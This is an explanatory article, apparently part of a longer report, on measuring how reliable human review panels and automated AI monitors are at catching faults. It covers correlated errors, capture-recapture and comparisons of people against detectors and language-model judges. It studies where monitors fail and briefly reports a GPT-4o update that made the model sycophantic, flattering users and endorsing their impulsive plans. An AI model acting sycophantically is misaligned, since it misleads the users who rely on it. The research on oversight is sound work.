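Scoring reviewers on incomplete records can reward the wrong people. Suppose a draft is faulty, but two doctors put the chance of a fault at 5% and a third puts it at 60%. If the clinic releases the draft and records it as sound without discovering the fault, the first two get Brier scores of 0.0025 (lower is better) and the third gets 0.36. With the correct record, the first two would get 0.9025 and the third 0.16. Weights based on the incorrect record would give the doctor who suspected the fault less influence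 next time. Extremizing factors based on such records would also be distorted, because low ratings would look safer than they are.

Planted errors give the clinic reliable answers to test doctors against, but a short test gives only rough estimates of a doctor's accuracy and calibration, and her calibration may be different on real faults. Even in the tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that adjusting the average to fit past results sometimes added noise, particularly for the group with the least data.

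If the reviewers have no reliable track record, an unweighted average of their log odds, with a limit on extreme ratings, is a sensible starting point. The clinic can also ask each doctor to write down the evidence behind her rating, to check for overlap. If three doctors are worried about the same sentence, the clinic can count that evidence once. But if one doctor found an earlier clot in the patient's record and another learned by phone that the patient is short of breath, the clinic has good reason to treat the draft as more dangerous than either doctor thought.

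## How can a panel's reliability be measured when the right answer is unknown?

Suppose three doctors all approve 200 drafts in a row. They may have been right every time, or they may all have overlooked the same kind of fault. Their verdicts would be the same in both cases, so a clinic that has only the verdicts can't tell whether the panel is reliable.

One common solution is to treat a larger panel's verdict as the right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that read retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its developers checked it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Using a majority corrects many individual mistakes, but if most ophthalmologists overlook a certain sign of disease, the majority's answer will be wrong wherever that sign appears.

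Statistical methods can estimate how skilled each reviewer is from the pattern of agreement among their verdicts. These methods all depend on an assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related.

### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the reviewers' error rates together. Suppose three reviewers have judged ten drafts:

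| Drafts | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Flag | Flag | Approve | Faulty |
| 3, 4 | Flag | Approve | Flag | Faulty |
| 5 | Flag | Approve | Approve | Sound |
| 6 | Approve | Flag | Approve | Sound |
| 7 | Approve | Approve | Flag | Sound |
| 8, 9, 10 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Sound |

The method first guesses the right answers, for example by majority vote, which labels drafts 1 to 4 faulty and the other six sound. It then estimates each reviewer's error rates as if those labels were correct. Reviewer A flagged all four drafts labeled faulty and one of the six labeled sound. B and C each flagged two of the four and one of the six.

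Next it uses these rates to re-estimate the answers by Bayes' rule. For draft 5, the odds of a fault start at 4 to 6. A's flag multiplies them by 1/(1/6), or 6, and each approval multiplies them by 0.5/(5/6), or 0.6. The result is

(4/6) × 6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.44,

which is a probability of 59%. The method now rates draft 5 as probably faulty, although two of the three reviewers approved it.

The method then repeats both steps, counting draft 5 as 59% faulty when it re-estimates the error rates. The probability for draft 5 rises to 71%, then 74%, and eventually approaches 100%. By then the method estimates that A is never wrong and that B and C each have a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. B and C each agree with A on six drafts but with each other on only four. If errors are independent, this suggests that A is the accurate one, although ten drafts are far too few to be sure.

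Now suppose A really is always right, so drafts 1 to 5 are faulty, and B and C still have catch rates of 40% and false-alarm rates of 20% but make the same mistakes. Both flag drafts 1, 2 and 6 and approve the rest. The majority vote now gives a guess that drafts 1, 2 and 6 are faulty and the other seven are sound. Judged against those guesses, B and C are perfect, while A misses one of the three faulty drafts and raises false alarms on three of the seven sound ones. The method therefore ranks A last, although A is the best reviewer, and repeating the steps doesn't change this because B and C already match the guesses on every draft.

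More drafts wouldn't fix this. If reviewers are equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs and err independently, the share of outputs on which A and B agree, written a(AB), satisfies

2a(AB) − 1 = (2p(A) − 1) × (2p(B) − 1),

where p(A) and p(B) are their accuracies. Three reviewers give three such equations, which one can solve for the three accuracies if the reviewers are better than chance:

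(2p(A) − 1)² = (2a(AB) − 1) × (2a(AC) − 1) / (2a(BC) − 1).

Suppose the true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Independent errors would make B and C agree on 62% of outputs. If shared mistakes raise that to 80%, the estimates go badly wrong however many outputs the reviewers judge:

| Reviewer | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
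| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran into this problem with language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used Dawid-Skene to estimate the error rate of the better model in each pair. That rate is a ceiling on shared error, because two models can't both accept a false claim more often than the better one does. On claims about whether film reviews were positive or negative, the actual shared error was above the estimated ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs.

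### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered faults from the overlap between reviewers' findings. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults in a batch of drafts, B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found half of A's faults. If she also found half of all faults, her 15 imply a total of 30:

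estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25 different faults, so about five remain.

If the batch contains another ten faults that neither reviewer can see, their findings don't change and the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 40 and 15 faults remain undetected.

The estimate is also too low if some faults are merely harder to find. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy faults and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Each finds 20 on average, with an overlap of 13.6, so the estimate is about 29. The reviewers would think that three faults remained, when about 14 do. For two equally skilled reviewers, the estimate is roughly

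true total × m² / (m² + V),

where m is the average chance of finding a fault and V is the variance of that chance from one fault to another. Differences in difficulty have the same effect here as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. They make reviewers coincide more often than independent ones would, and capture-recapture mistakes this for thoroughness.

Reviewers also have to write down what is wrong with a draft. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges and clinicians who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely named the same omission. Counting two such flags as one fault would inflate the overlap and lower the estimate. False alarms tend to raise the estimate because often only one reviewer reports them. Somebody therefore has to confirm that each fault is real.

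Software researchers have tested the method on people inspecting requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from two experiments with four documents. The data came from 12 professionals in one experiment and 13 in the other, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The researchers knew how many defects each document contained because they had put back 15 to 29 real ones, which people had made while writing the document or had discovered later.

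The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, the shortfall could be substantial and no version of the method was accurate enough, so it is unsuitable for the usual panel of three.

For larger groups, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of faults found by k reviewers and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one reviewer found. If five reviewers find 25 faults, ten of which only one reviewer found, the estimate is 25 + 0.8 × 10, or 33. Many faults found by only one reviewer suggest that everyone missed others, but faults in a blind spot shared by all the reviewers never add to that count. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favoured the same estimator, but that the field still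 needed experience of applying it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they proposed a correction factor based on experience. Briand and colleagues tried to correct their estimates using the estimation errors from other inspections, but found this approach had limits in theory and in their data. It also requires earlier inspections for which the true number of faults is known.

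### Does agreement with colleagues show skill?

A simpler approach ranks reviewers by how often they agree with their colleagues. Kurvers, Argenziano and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed mathematically and in simulations that such agreement can predict accuracy. They confirmed this with people's judgments about breast cancer, skin cancer, world events and general knowledge. The participants included 40 dermatologists, 90 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project and 100 people who picked the larger of two American cities, according to Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at who makes the most accurate decisions in expert groups?*. Kurvers explains there that good experts are good in similar ways, while poor performers differ widely in how they go wrong.

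This works only if colleagues are usually right. A reviewer with accuracy p agrees with an independent colleague of accuracy q on a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of outputs, which rises with p only when q is above one half. On the ketoacidosis draft, which five of 20 physicians flagged, each of those five agreed with four of the other 19. Each physician who missed the fault agreed with 14.

Similarity to colleagues also reveals less about a reviewer when faults are rare. If 1% of outputs are faulty and the colleagues have the EduPanel rates (a 44% catch rate and 10% false alarms), a perfect reviewer would agree with one of them on 89.5% of outputs. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would agree on 89.7%. Similarity can therefore identify reviewers who raise many false alarms, but not those who catch subtle failures.

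Confidence has a similar weakness. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered alone and took the more confident person's answer. This generally helped, but on questions most people got wrong, it did worse than the better individual. People's confidence depended on how common their answer was rather than whether it was correct.

### Who judges the reviewers?

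A clinic could ask a senior doctor to rate the reviewers, but she makes mistakes too. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models this problem with a judge who estimates each reviewer's accuracy by how often the two of them would agree. If the judge is right 60% of the time, she rates a reviewer who is right 90% of the time at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, and one who is right 60% of the time at 52%. Both ratings are too low, but the more accurate reviewer still gets the higher one.

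That is often good enough. In one of their examples, five reviewers are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 82% of the time, and the best possible weights raise this to 90%. Weights from the judge who is right only 60% of the time give 89.8%. She would have to be right more than 96% of the time to produce the best possible weights.

In the simulations, adding a second judge rarely helped, and sometimes a panel did better with no judge. A judge who is wrong more often than right ranks the reviewers backwards. These results come from theory and simulations that assume independent errors, not from data on people. A senior doctor judging reviewers she trained may miss the same faults they do, and would then give the most weight to the reviewers whose errors match her own.

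### Keeping shared bias in the calculation

Two papers from November 2026 directly address errors that reviewers share, mostly using language models as reviewers. *JABER* checks labels by weighing the chance that a label is right against the chance that reviewers share a bias towards a wrong one.

Suppose unbiased reviewers support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, but a shared bias makes them support the wrong label 73% of the time. More reviews then can't separate a right label from a wrong one that the bias favours. If the label starts with a 60% chance of being right and the bias has a 25% chance of being present, and 73% of a long series of reviews support the label, the probability that it is right settles at

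(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 82%.

A method that assumed independent errors would become ever more certain that the label was right.

A different kind of evidence can expose an error that judges share. In one test, researchers gave two models a note with the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*. Both models, in turn, accepted the false claim that the book was not published on 21 September 1937. JABER estimated a 75.6% probability that they were right, but still sent the claim to another model that hadn't seen the note. That model looked up the evidence and corrected the label.

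JABER made no errors on 40 such claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. Several simpler methods also made none, so JABER's main advantage over them was lower cost. The researchers set JABER's probabilities using 16 other claims with known answers, so it still needed some right answers to begin with.

On another dataset, agreement from additional models gave almost no indication of whether a first model's choice was right. The additional models supported that choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, although only 18 of the choices were wrong.

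The paper's evidence on people is thin. In 75 of 76 cases where two experts had agreed, a third agreed with them. But the researchers treated the first two experts' agreement as the right answer, so this comparison couldn't reveal a mistake that all three had made.

### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

A contradiction can prove an error without an answer key. A model that labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error.

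In an illustration by Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the contradiction proves they share an error. In the other four, the answers are consistent but wrong, and nobody can tell them from correct answers without knowing the truth.

No analysis of the same verdicts can close this gap. If the other statement in a pair were the true one, a shared correct answer would become a shared error, yet every verdict would stay the same. Contradictions can therefore establish a minimum amount of false agreement, but nothing in the verdicts can prove that the remaining agreement is correct.

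Gorbett and colleagues used 15 models whose parameters anyone can download to measure the gap between the errors models share and the errors that contradictions reveal. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Of the statements that two models both accepted on three of the four datasets, typically 8% to 37% were false, but checking for contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

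The check also finds fewer errors when reviewers are more consistent. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read truth judgments from the models' internal activity. Those trained on both statements of each pair contradicted themselves less, so more of their shared errors went undetected.

A clinic could try something similar by showing each doctor two versions of a draft with opposite advice, some weeks apart. If only one version is acceptable, a doctor who approves both has made a mistake. But a doctor who firmly believes the wrong advice will reject the correct version and never contradict herself.

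### Checks that bring in new information

A clinic needs information beyond its reviewers' verdicts to learn how often they are all wrong together. Planted errors are the most direct source, because the clinic knows where they are. The clinic can also use them to estimate roughly how many real faults the panel missed. Suppose a panel catches 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%, and finds 12 real faults in the same batch. If real faults are as easy to find as planted errors, the batch contained about 30 real faults (12/0.4), and the panel missed about 18 of them.

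If real faults are harder to find than planted ones and the panel catches only 20% of them, there were 60 real faults and the panel missed 48. The clinic can't learn this from the planted errors. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, such as a wrong dose, while the faults that escape may be ones nobody on the staff would think of. Reusing real faults, as Briand and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic, but the clinic can reuse only faults that somebody has already found.

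Planting errors also takes work. Someone has to write convincing ones, doctors spend time on drafts that no patient needs, and the clinic has to make sure that none of those drafts reaches a patient. Even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate, since catching 20 of them is compatible with a true catch rate from about 28% to 54%.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs tests the panel on real faults. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for AI judges. They also recommend randomly reviewing cases where the judge and the clinicians agree, because both may have made the same mistake, and they say auditors shouldn't know the judge's verdict. For a panel, the clinic could mix flagged and unflagged drafts so that an auditor can't guess what her colleagues decided.

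The main difficulty is that missed faults are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, three independent reviewers under the any-flag rule caught 82 of 100 faults. The other 18 were among the 7,235 unflagged outputs. A flawless auditor who read 300 of these at random would have about a 47% chance of finding no faults. Even if the auditor found none, there could still be about 70 missed faults, which would mean a catch rate as low as 54%.

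Real auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who wrongly flagged 2% of sound drafts would raise about six false alarms in the sample of 300, which would contain only about one real fault. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. An auditor with the same training and information as the panel may also share its blind spots, so an audit needs something the panel lacked, as does the closer look in two-stage review.

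Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's reading of the draft. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients at 393 hospitals. Because the records showed who had died or had complications, the calculator's developers could check every prediction against what happened.

However, outcomes arrive slowly and are hard to interpret, because a patient may recover despite bad advice or come to harm despite good advice. If one missed fault in 20 led to visible harm, the 18 missed faults in the example would produce about one case of visible harm in 10,000 drafts. The clinic also never learns what would have happened had it sent the drafts the panel stopped, so outcomes can't show how many of them were false alarms.

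Still, tracing even one harm to a draft may reveal a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant and no auditor had noticed. The clinic can then search its approved drafts for the same fault and plant versions of it in later tests.

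## When do a few people catch what an automated monitor misses?

An automated monitor can read every draft a clinic produces for a few cents each, so a panel is worth paying for only if it catches faults the monitor misses. The closest test of a small panel against automated monitors used a related task, telling AI-written articles from human ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used 150 nonfiction articles from American publications and another 150 that language models wrote with the same titles and similar lengths. Five freelancers who often used language models for writing or editing judged all 300. They had no training and never learned which of their answers were wrong.

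The five panelists' majority verdict was wrong on only one article, mistaking a model's writing for a person's. Working alone, each panelist made between 12 and 64 mistakes.

The articles came in five batches of 60. The AI articles in the easiest batch were written by OpenAI's GPT-4o without any disguise, while those in the hardest were written by its o1-Pro model to sound human.

| Judge | GPT-4o articles caught | Disguised o1-Pro articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged in the o1-Pro batch |
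|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram, version for disguised text | 100% | 96.7% | 10% |
| Pangram, standard version | 100% | 90% | 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |

Only Pangram, a commercial detector, matched the panel. Over all 300 articles, its version for disguised text missed one AI article and wrongly flagged four human ones. The panel made one mistake, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

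The experts' mistakes overlapped very little. Given each person's error rates in each batch, independent errors would have produced about 1.3 wrong majority verdicts, and there was one. A single error can't rule out a moderate correlation, but correlated mistakes evidently reduced the panel's accuracy only slightly. The panel stayed accurate even when one member's detection rate fell to five of the 30 undisguised o1-Pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because the other four still caught nearly all of them.

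Majority voting suited this panel because most of its members caught far more than half of the AI articles. The any-flag rule would have wrongly accused roughly a quarter of the human authors. The panelists' skill mattered more than the choice between these rules. Four other people, who rarely or never used language models for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They were nearly as confident as the experts. Five such people judging independently and deciding by majority vote would catch 62% of the AI articles and wrongly flag 53% of the human ones.

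The result may not carry over to subtle failures. Signs of AI writing, such as favourite words and formulaic endings, run through a whole article, so a reader has many chances to notice them. A reader has fewer chances to notice a single fault, such as a draft leaving out the risk of a blood clot.

### People and detectors on newer models

Detectors have improved greatly since that test. Russell and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the articles using a guide based on the experts' explanations, but it caught only one of the 30 disguised o1-Pro articles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the latest models need only a simple prompt to detect AI writing. On more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

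Trained detectors can fail on a model they haven't seen. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts fully human shortly after that model came out, but did much better after an update in May 2026. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a similar failure on mathematical papers, where Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI-written or mixed.

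Experienced people may adapt faster. OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments, and four of the five experts continued to catch at least 90% of the AI articles. They also began to look for signs of human writing, such as the repeated use of "says" where a model would write "notes" or "explains". It is unclear how well such a panel would do against the models of late 2026.

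Ordinary readers couldn't reliably tell news articles written by humans from those written by six language models in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people. Their accuracy also fell after about 30 articles, which is a problem for any panel with a long queue.

### Do people share fewer mistakes than models do?

The five experts made nearly independent mistakes, whereas the nine language models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent voters. Kohli asked the models, which came from seven companies or model families, to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had made independent mistakes at the same rates, the majority would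 have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy to 70.7%, and weighting the models by their measured accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the models' errors were independent. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

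Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same items, about twice as many as the models' labels. This comparison favours people. The data gave only how many of 100 people chose each answer to an item, so Kohli drew the ten labels at random from those totals. This imitates a panel of strangers, whereas a clinic's doctors may have trained together and work from the same guidelines.

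The more serious problem is that the answer counted as right was the majority answer of the same 100 people, so the scores hide any mistake that most of them share. Suppose people are wrong 20% of the time on most yes-or-no items, but a tenth of the items mislead 80% of them. When their answers are scored against the truth, their errors have a correlation of 0.17, and ten people are worth about four independent votes. When they are scored against the majority answer, 20% of people are marked wrong on every item, including the misleading ones. The measured correlation falls to zero, and the ten people seem to be worth ten independent votes.

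The finding about models doesn't depend on this scoring. On another set of 1,000 items, which had fixed right answers, the nine models were worth 2.0 independent votes. But people's errors can be almost as correlated on questions with known answers. The medical trainees who read CT scans without AI help had an error correlation of about 0.36, so nine such trainees would be worth 2.3 independent votes.

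### Faults that the automated check wasn't looking for

People have a clearer advantage when a fault falls outside what the automated check measures. Software tests, for example, check whether code behaves correctly, but not whether anyone could maintain it. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

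Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one.

That was a small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR (2026) therefore recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that OpenAI's annotators had screened. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for how often they rejected good human work, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the automated tests.

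The adjustment was large because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. If the other 32% were all false alarms and reviewers erred independently, a panel of three would reject 24% of good patches by majority vote, and 69% if one rejection were enough. Some of the rejections probably reflect taste or changed standards, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to acceptance.

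METR assigned one maintainer to each patch, so the experiment shows what one skilled person, rather than a panel, can add to a set of tests. A language model that reads the code might also have noticed some of the problems. METR points out that the AI had one attempt at each patch, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again.

OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

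OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no automated evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so the testers' unease was the only warning from the final checks. But the testers mostly complained about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The case is limited evidence for human panels because OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. It also doesn't show that people in general catch such failures, since a few experienced testers noticed something that a larger group of users liked and had rewarded. OpenAI believes that using those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal helped make the model more sycophantic.

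### Missing information

Automated monitors are also weak at detecting omissions. The monitors that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at telling a clinical note with an omission from the complete version of the same note. The task is even harder in a real clinic, where there is no complete version for comparison. Two of the eight designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of sound notes. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of sound notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

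Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Asking the same monitor eight times and combining its answers didn't help much, as one would expect if every answer has the same weakness. The monitor did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note.

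| Procedure | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes where the separate checks and the best ordinary monitor disagreed, and sided with the separate checks every time. Both new procedures still missed most omissions. They did worst when the omitted fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the note left an examination finding out of the examination section but mentioned it in the diagnosis.

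Physicians reviewing AI replies to patients each caught a quarter to a third of omissions. Three independent reviewers with that catch rate would find 58% to 70% of omissions under the any-flag rule, more than the best monitor in the table. This is only a rough indication that a panel could help, because the physicians had a different task and nobody reported their false alarms.

AI systems show the same weakness when they review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system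 flagged its absence.

If the 11 systems Litvak lists made mistakes independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be less than one in 5,000. They all missed seven in 100, which looks like a shared blind spot, although some of these omissions may just be very hard to notice. Litvak expects that a careful human reviewer would have asked for the missing statement, but his experiment had no human reviewers to test this.

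### Why pooling findings can work when voting doesn't

Combining systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 in Litvak's test but gained almost nothing in Kohli's. The two tests may have used different models, but the difference in results is probably due mainly to how the researchers combined the systems' results.

Kohli's models voted on a fixed set of answers. If one model chose "contradiction" and eight chose "neutral", the votes alone couldn't show whether the lone model had caught something the others missed or made a mistake. Pooling the answers wouldn't have helped, because it would only have produced a list of the options. Litvak's systems wrote comments on a paper, and he counted an error as caught if at least one system pointed it out, which is the any-flag rule applied to each error separately.

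A majority vote would discard a fault that only one reviewer finds, but a pooled list keeps it. That reviewer can also show the others where the fault is, and checking a specific objection is often much easier than finding the fault.

False findings accumulate as well. Litvak's 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or 360 per paper, and he didn't measure how many were wrong. Many were surely duplicates, and others may have been right about faults in the original papers, but someone would still have to sort them. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some of them twice. That is at least seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the papers. At seven minutes each, the 360 comments on one paper would take 42 hours to sort.

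Experts also disagree when they judge the same material. When two of Kim's scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Pooling therefore works best for faults that someone can check by looking, such as a wrong dose or a function that crashes. It helps less with a vague worry like the one OpenAI's testers had, because checking it takes the same judgment as raising it.

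### Where automated reviewers do better

The strongest evidence for monitors comes from the same study by Kim and colleagues. They recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the journals' own reviewers and others by three AI systems. The scientists judged each criticism separately and chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

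| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewer is a demanding standard, because the reviewers were experts reviewing papers for leading journals and the scientists picked the best one after seeing all the reviews. GPT-5.2 still had a clearly higher share of useful criticisms, and the other two models did about as well as the best human. However, all three models were wrong more often than that reviewer.

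The shares partly reflect the length of the reviews. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews had 8.8 on average. A reviewer who makes only five points can leave out the trivial ones, which raises the share that are useful, although Kim and colleagues think the limit made the test stricter for the AI. The best human reviewers received more ratings of "correct, significant and well supported" than GPT-5.2 (544 against 259), but the limit may have stopped GPT-5.2 from finding more.

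People and AI also found different things. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. The three AI systems together missed 41% of the human reviewers' most useful criticisms. This doesn't show that people have special insight, since a second human raised 25.8% of the points on a human reviewer's list, about the same as the 27.1% raised by one AI system.

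The AI systems' main weakness was that they made similar criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI systems made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. The AI systems' shorter lists exaggerate this difference, because two identical lists of four points match in a quarter of their pairs, while two identical lists of nine match in only a ninth. Allowing for this would reduce the ratio from about seven to about three. A second and third AI system therefore add less than a second and third person would. One AI system covered 26.9% of the human criticisms and three covered 46.3%, but three independent systems would have covered 61%.

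A smaller comparison also favours monitors. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems. A language-model judge agreed with the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. It also agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. If that holds up, the model could replace one of the experts with little loss. But eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%, and because the test treats the experts' majority as correct, it can't show whether the model catches what they miss.

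Language models can also be biased judges of AI work. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human reviews first, but an uncalibrated automated judge gave them a chess-style Elo rating of 310 and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but struggled to tell good analysis from plausible mistakes. A better judge might do well, but a monitor that mistakes fluent writing for good work would be especially poor at catching subtle failures.

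### Skill, shared mistakes, volume and cost

How skilled panel members must be depends heavily on the decision rule. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71% of faults. Three independent reviewers would match that under the any-flag rule if each caught 34%, but under majority rule each would have to catch about 64%. The physicians who reviewed AI replies to patients would fall just short of 34%, while the experts who judged AI-written articles would exceed 64%.

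When reviewers miss the same faults, each has to catch more of the rest for the panel to match the monitor. If all three reviewers miss the same 20% of faults, each has to catch 41% of all faults for an any-flag panel to match it. If they all miss the same 30%, adding more reviewers with the same gap can't close the difference. But a panel with a lower overall catch rate than the monitor can still be useful if it catches faults the monitor misses. For example, seven doctors who reliably noticed missing warnings would be worth having even if they overlooked many wrong numbers.

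An automated monitor can check more material than a small panel can, and faster. Kim and colleagues report that the conference AAAI-26 had AI systems review all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track. Russell and colleagues' annotators earned $2 per article and about $15 to $30 an hour, which implies four to eight minutes per article. At that pace, five people would need between 3,300 and 6,700 hours in total to each read 10,000 articles. The readers would also tire, and would see faults so rarely that they might stop expecting them.

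The same test gives a rough cost comparison. Five freelancers' verdicts on an article cost $10. Desai and colleagues put the price of judging 1,000 documents at $376 for Pangram 4.1 and $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, or about 38 cents and 3 cents per document. Doctors would charge far more than the freelancers did, so the gap would be wider in medicine.

Whether a panel is worth it depends on how much harm each extra catch prevents. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 10,000 drafts are faulty. If a monitor would catch 70 of them for $270 and a panel of five would catch 95 for $100,000, each of the 25 extra catches would cost about $4,000. If the clinic could pick out 500 high-risk drafts containing half of the faults, and the catch rates stayed the same, the panel would cost $5,000 and each extra catch about $400.

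## Should people and automated monitors be combined?

A clinic can use both a panel and a monitor, and the main reason to do so is that people and models may miss different faults. Kohli's nine language models were worth only about two independent votes, so adding a doctor to a monitor might help more than adding a second monitor.

### Do people and models make different mistakes?

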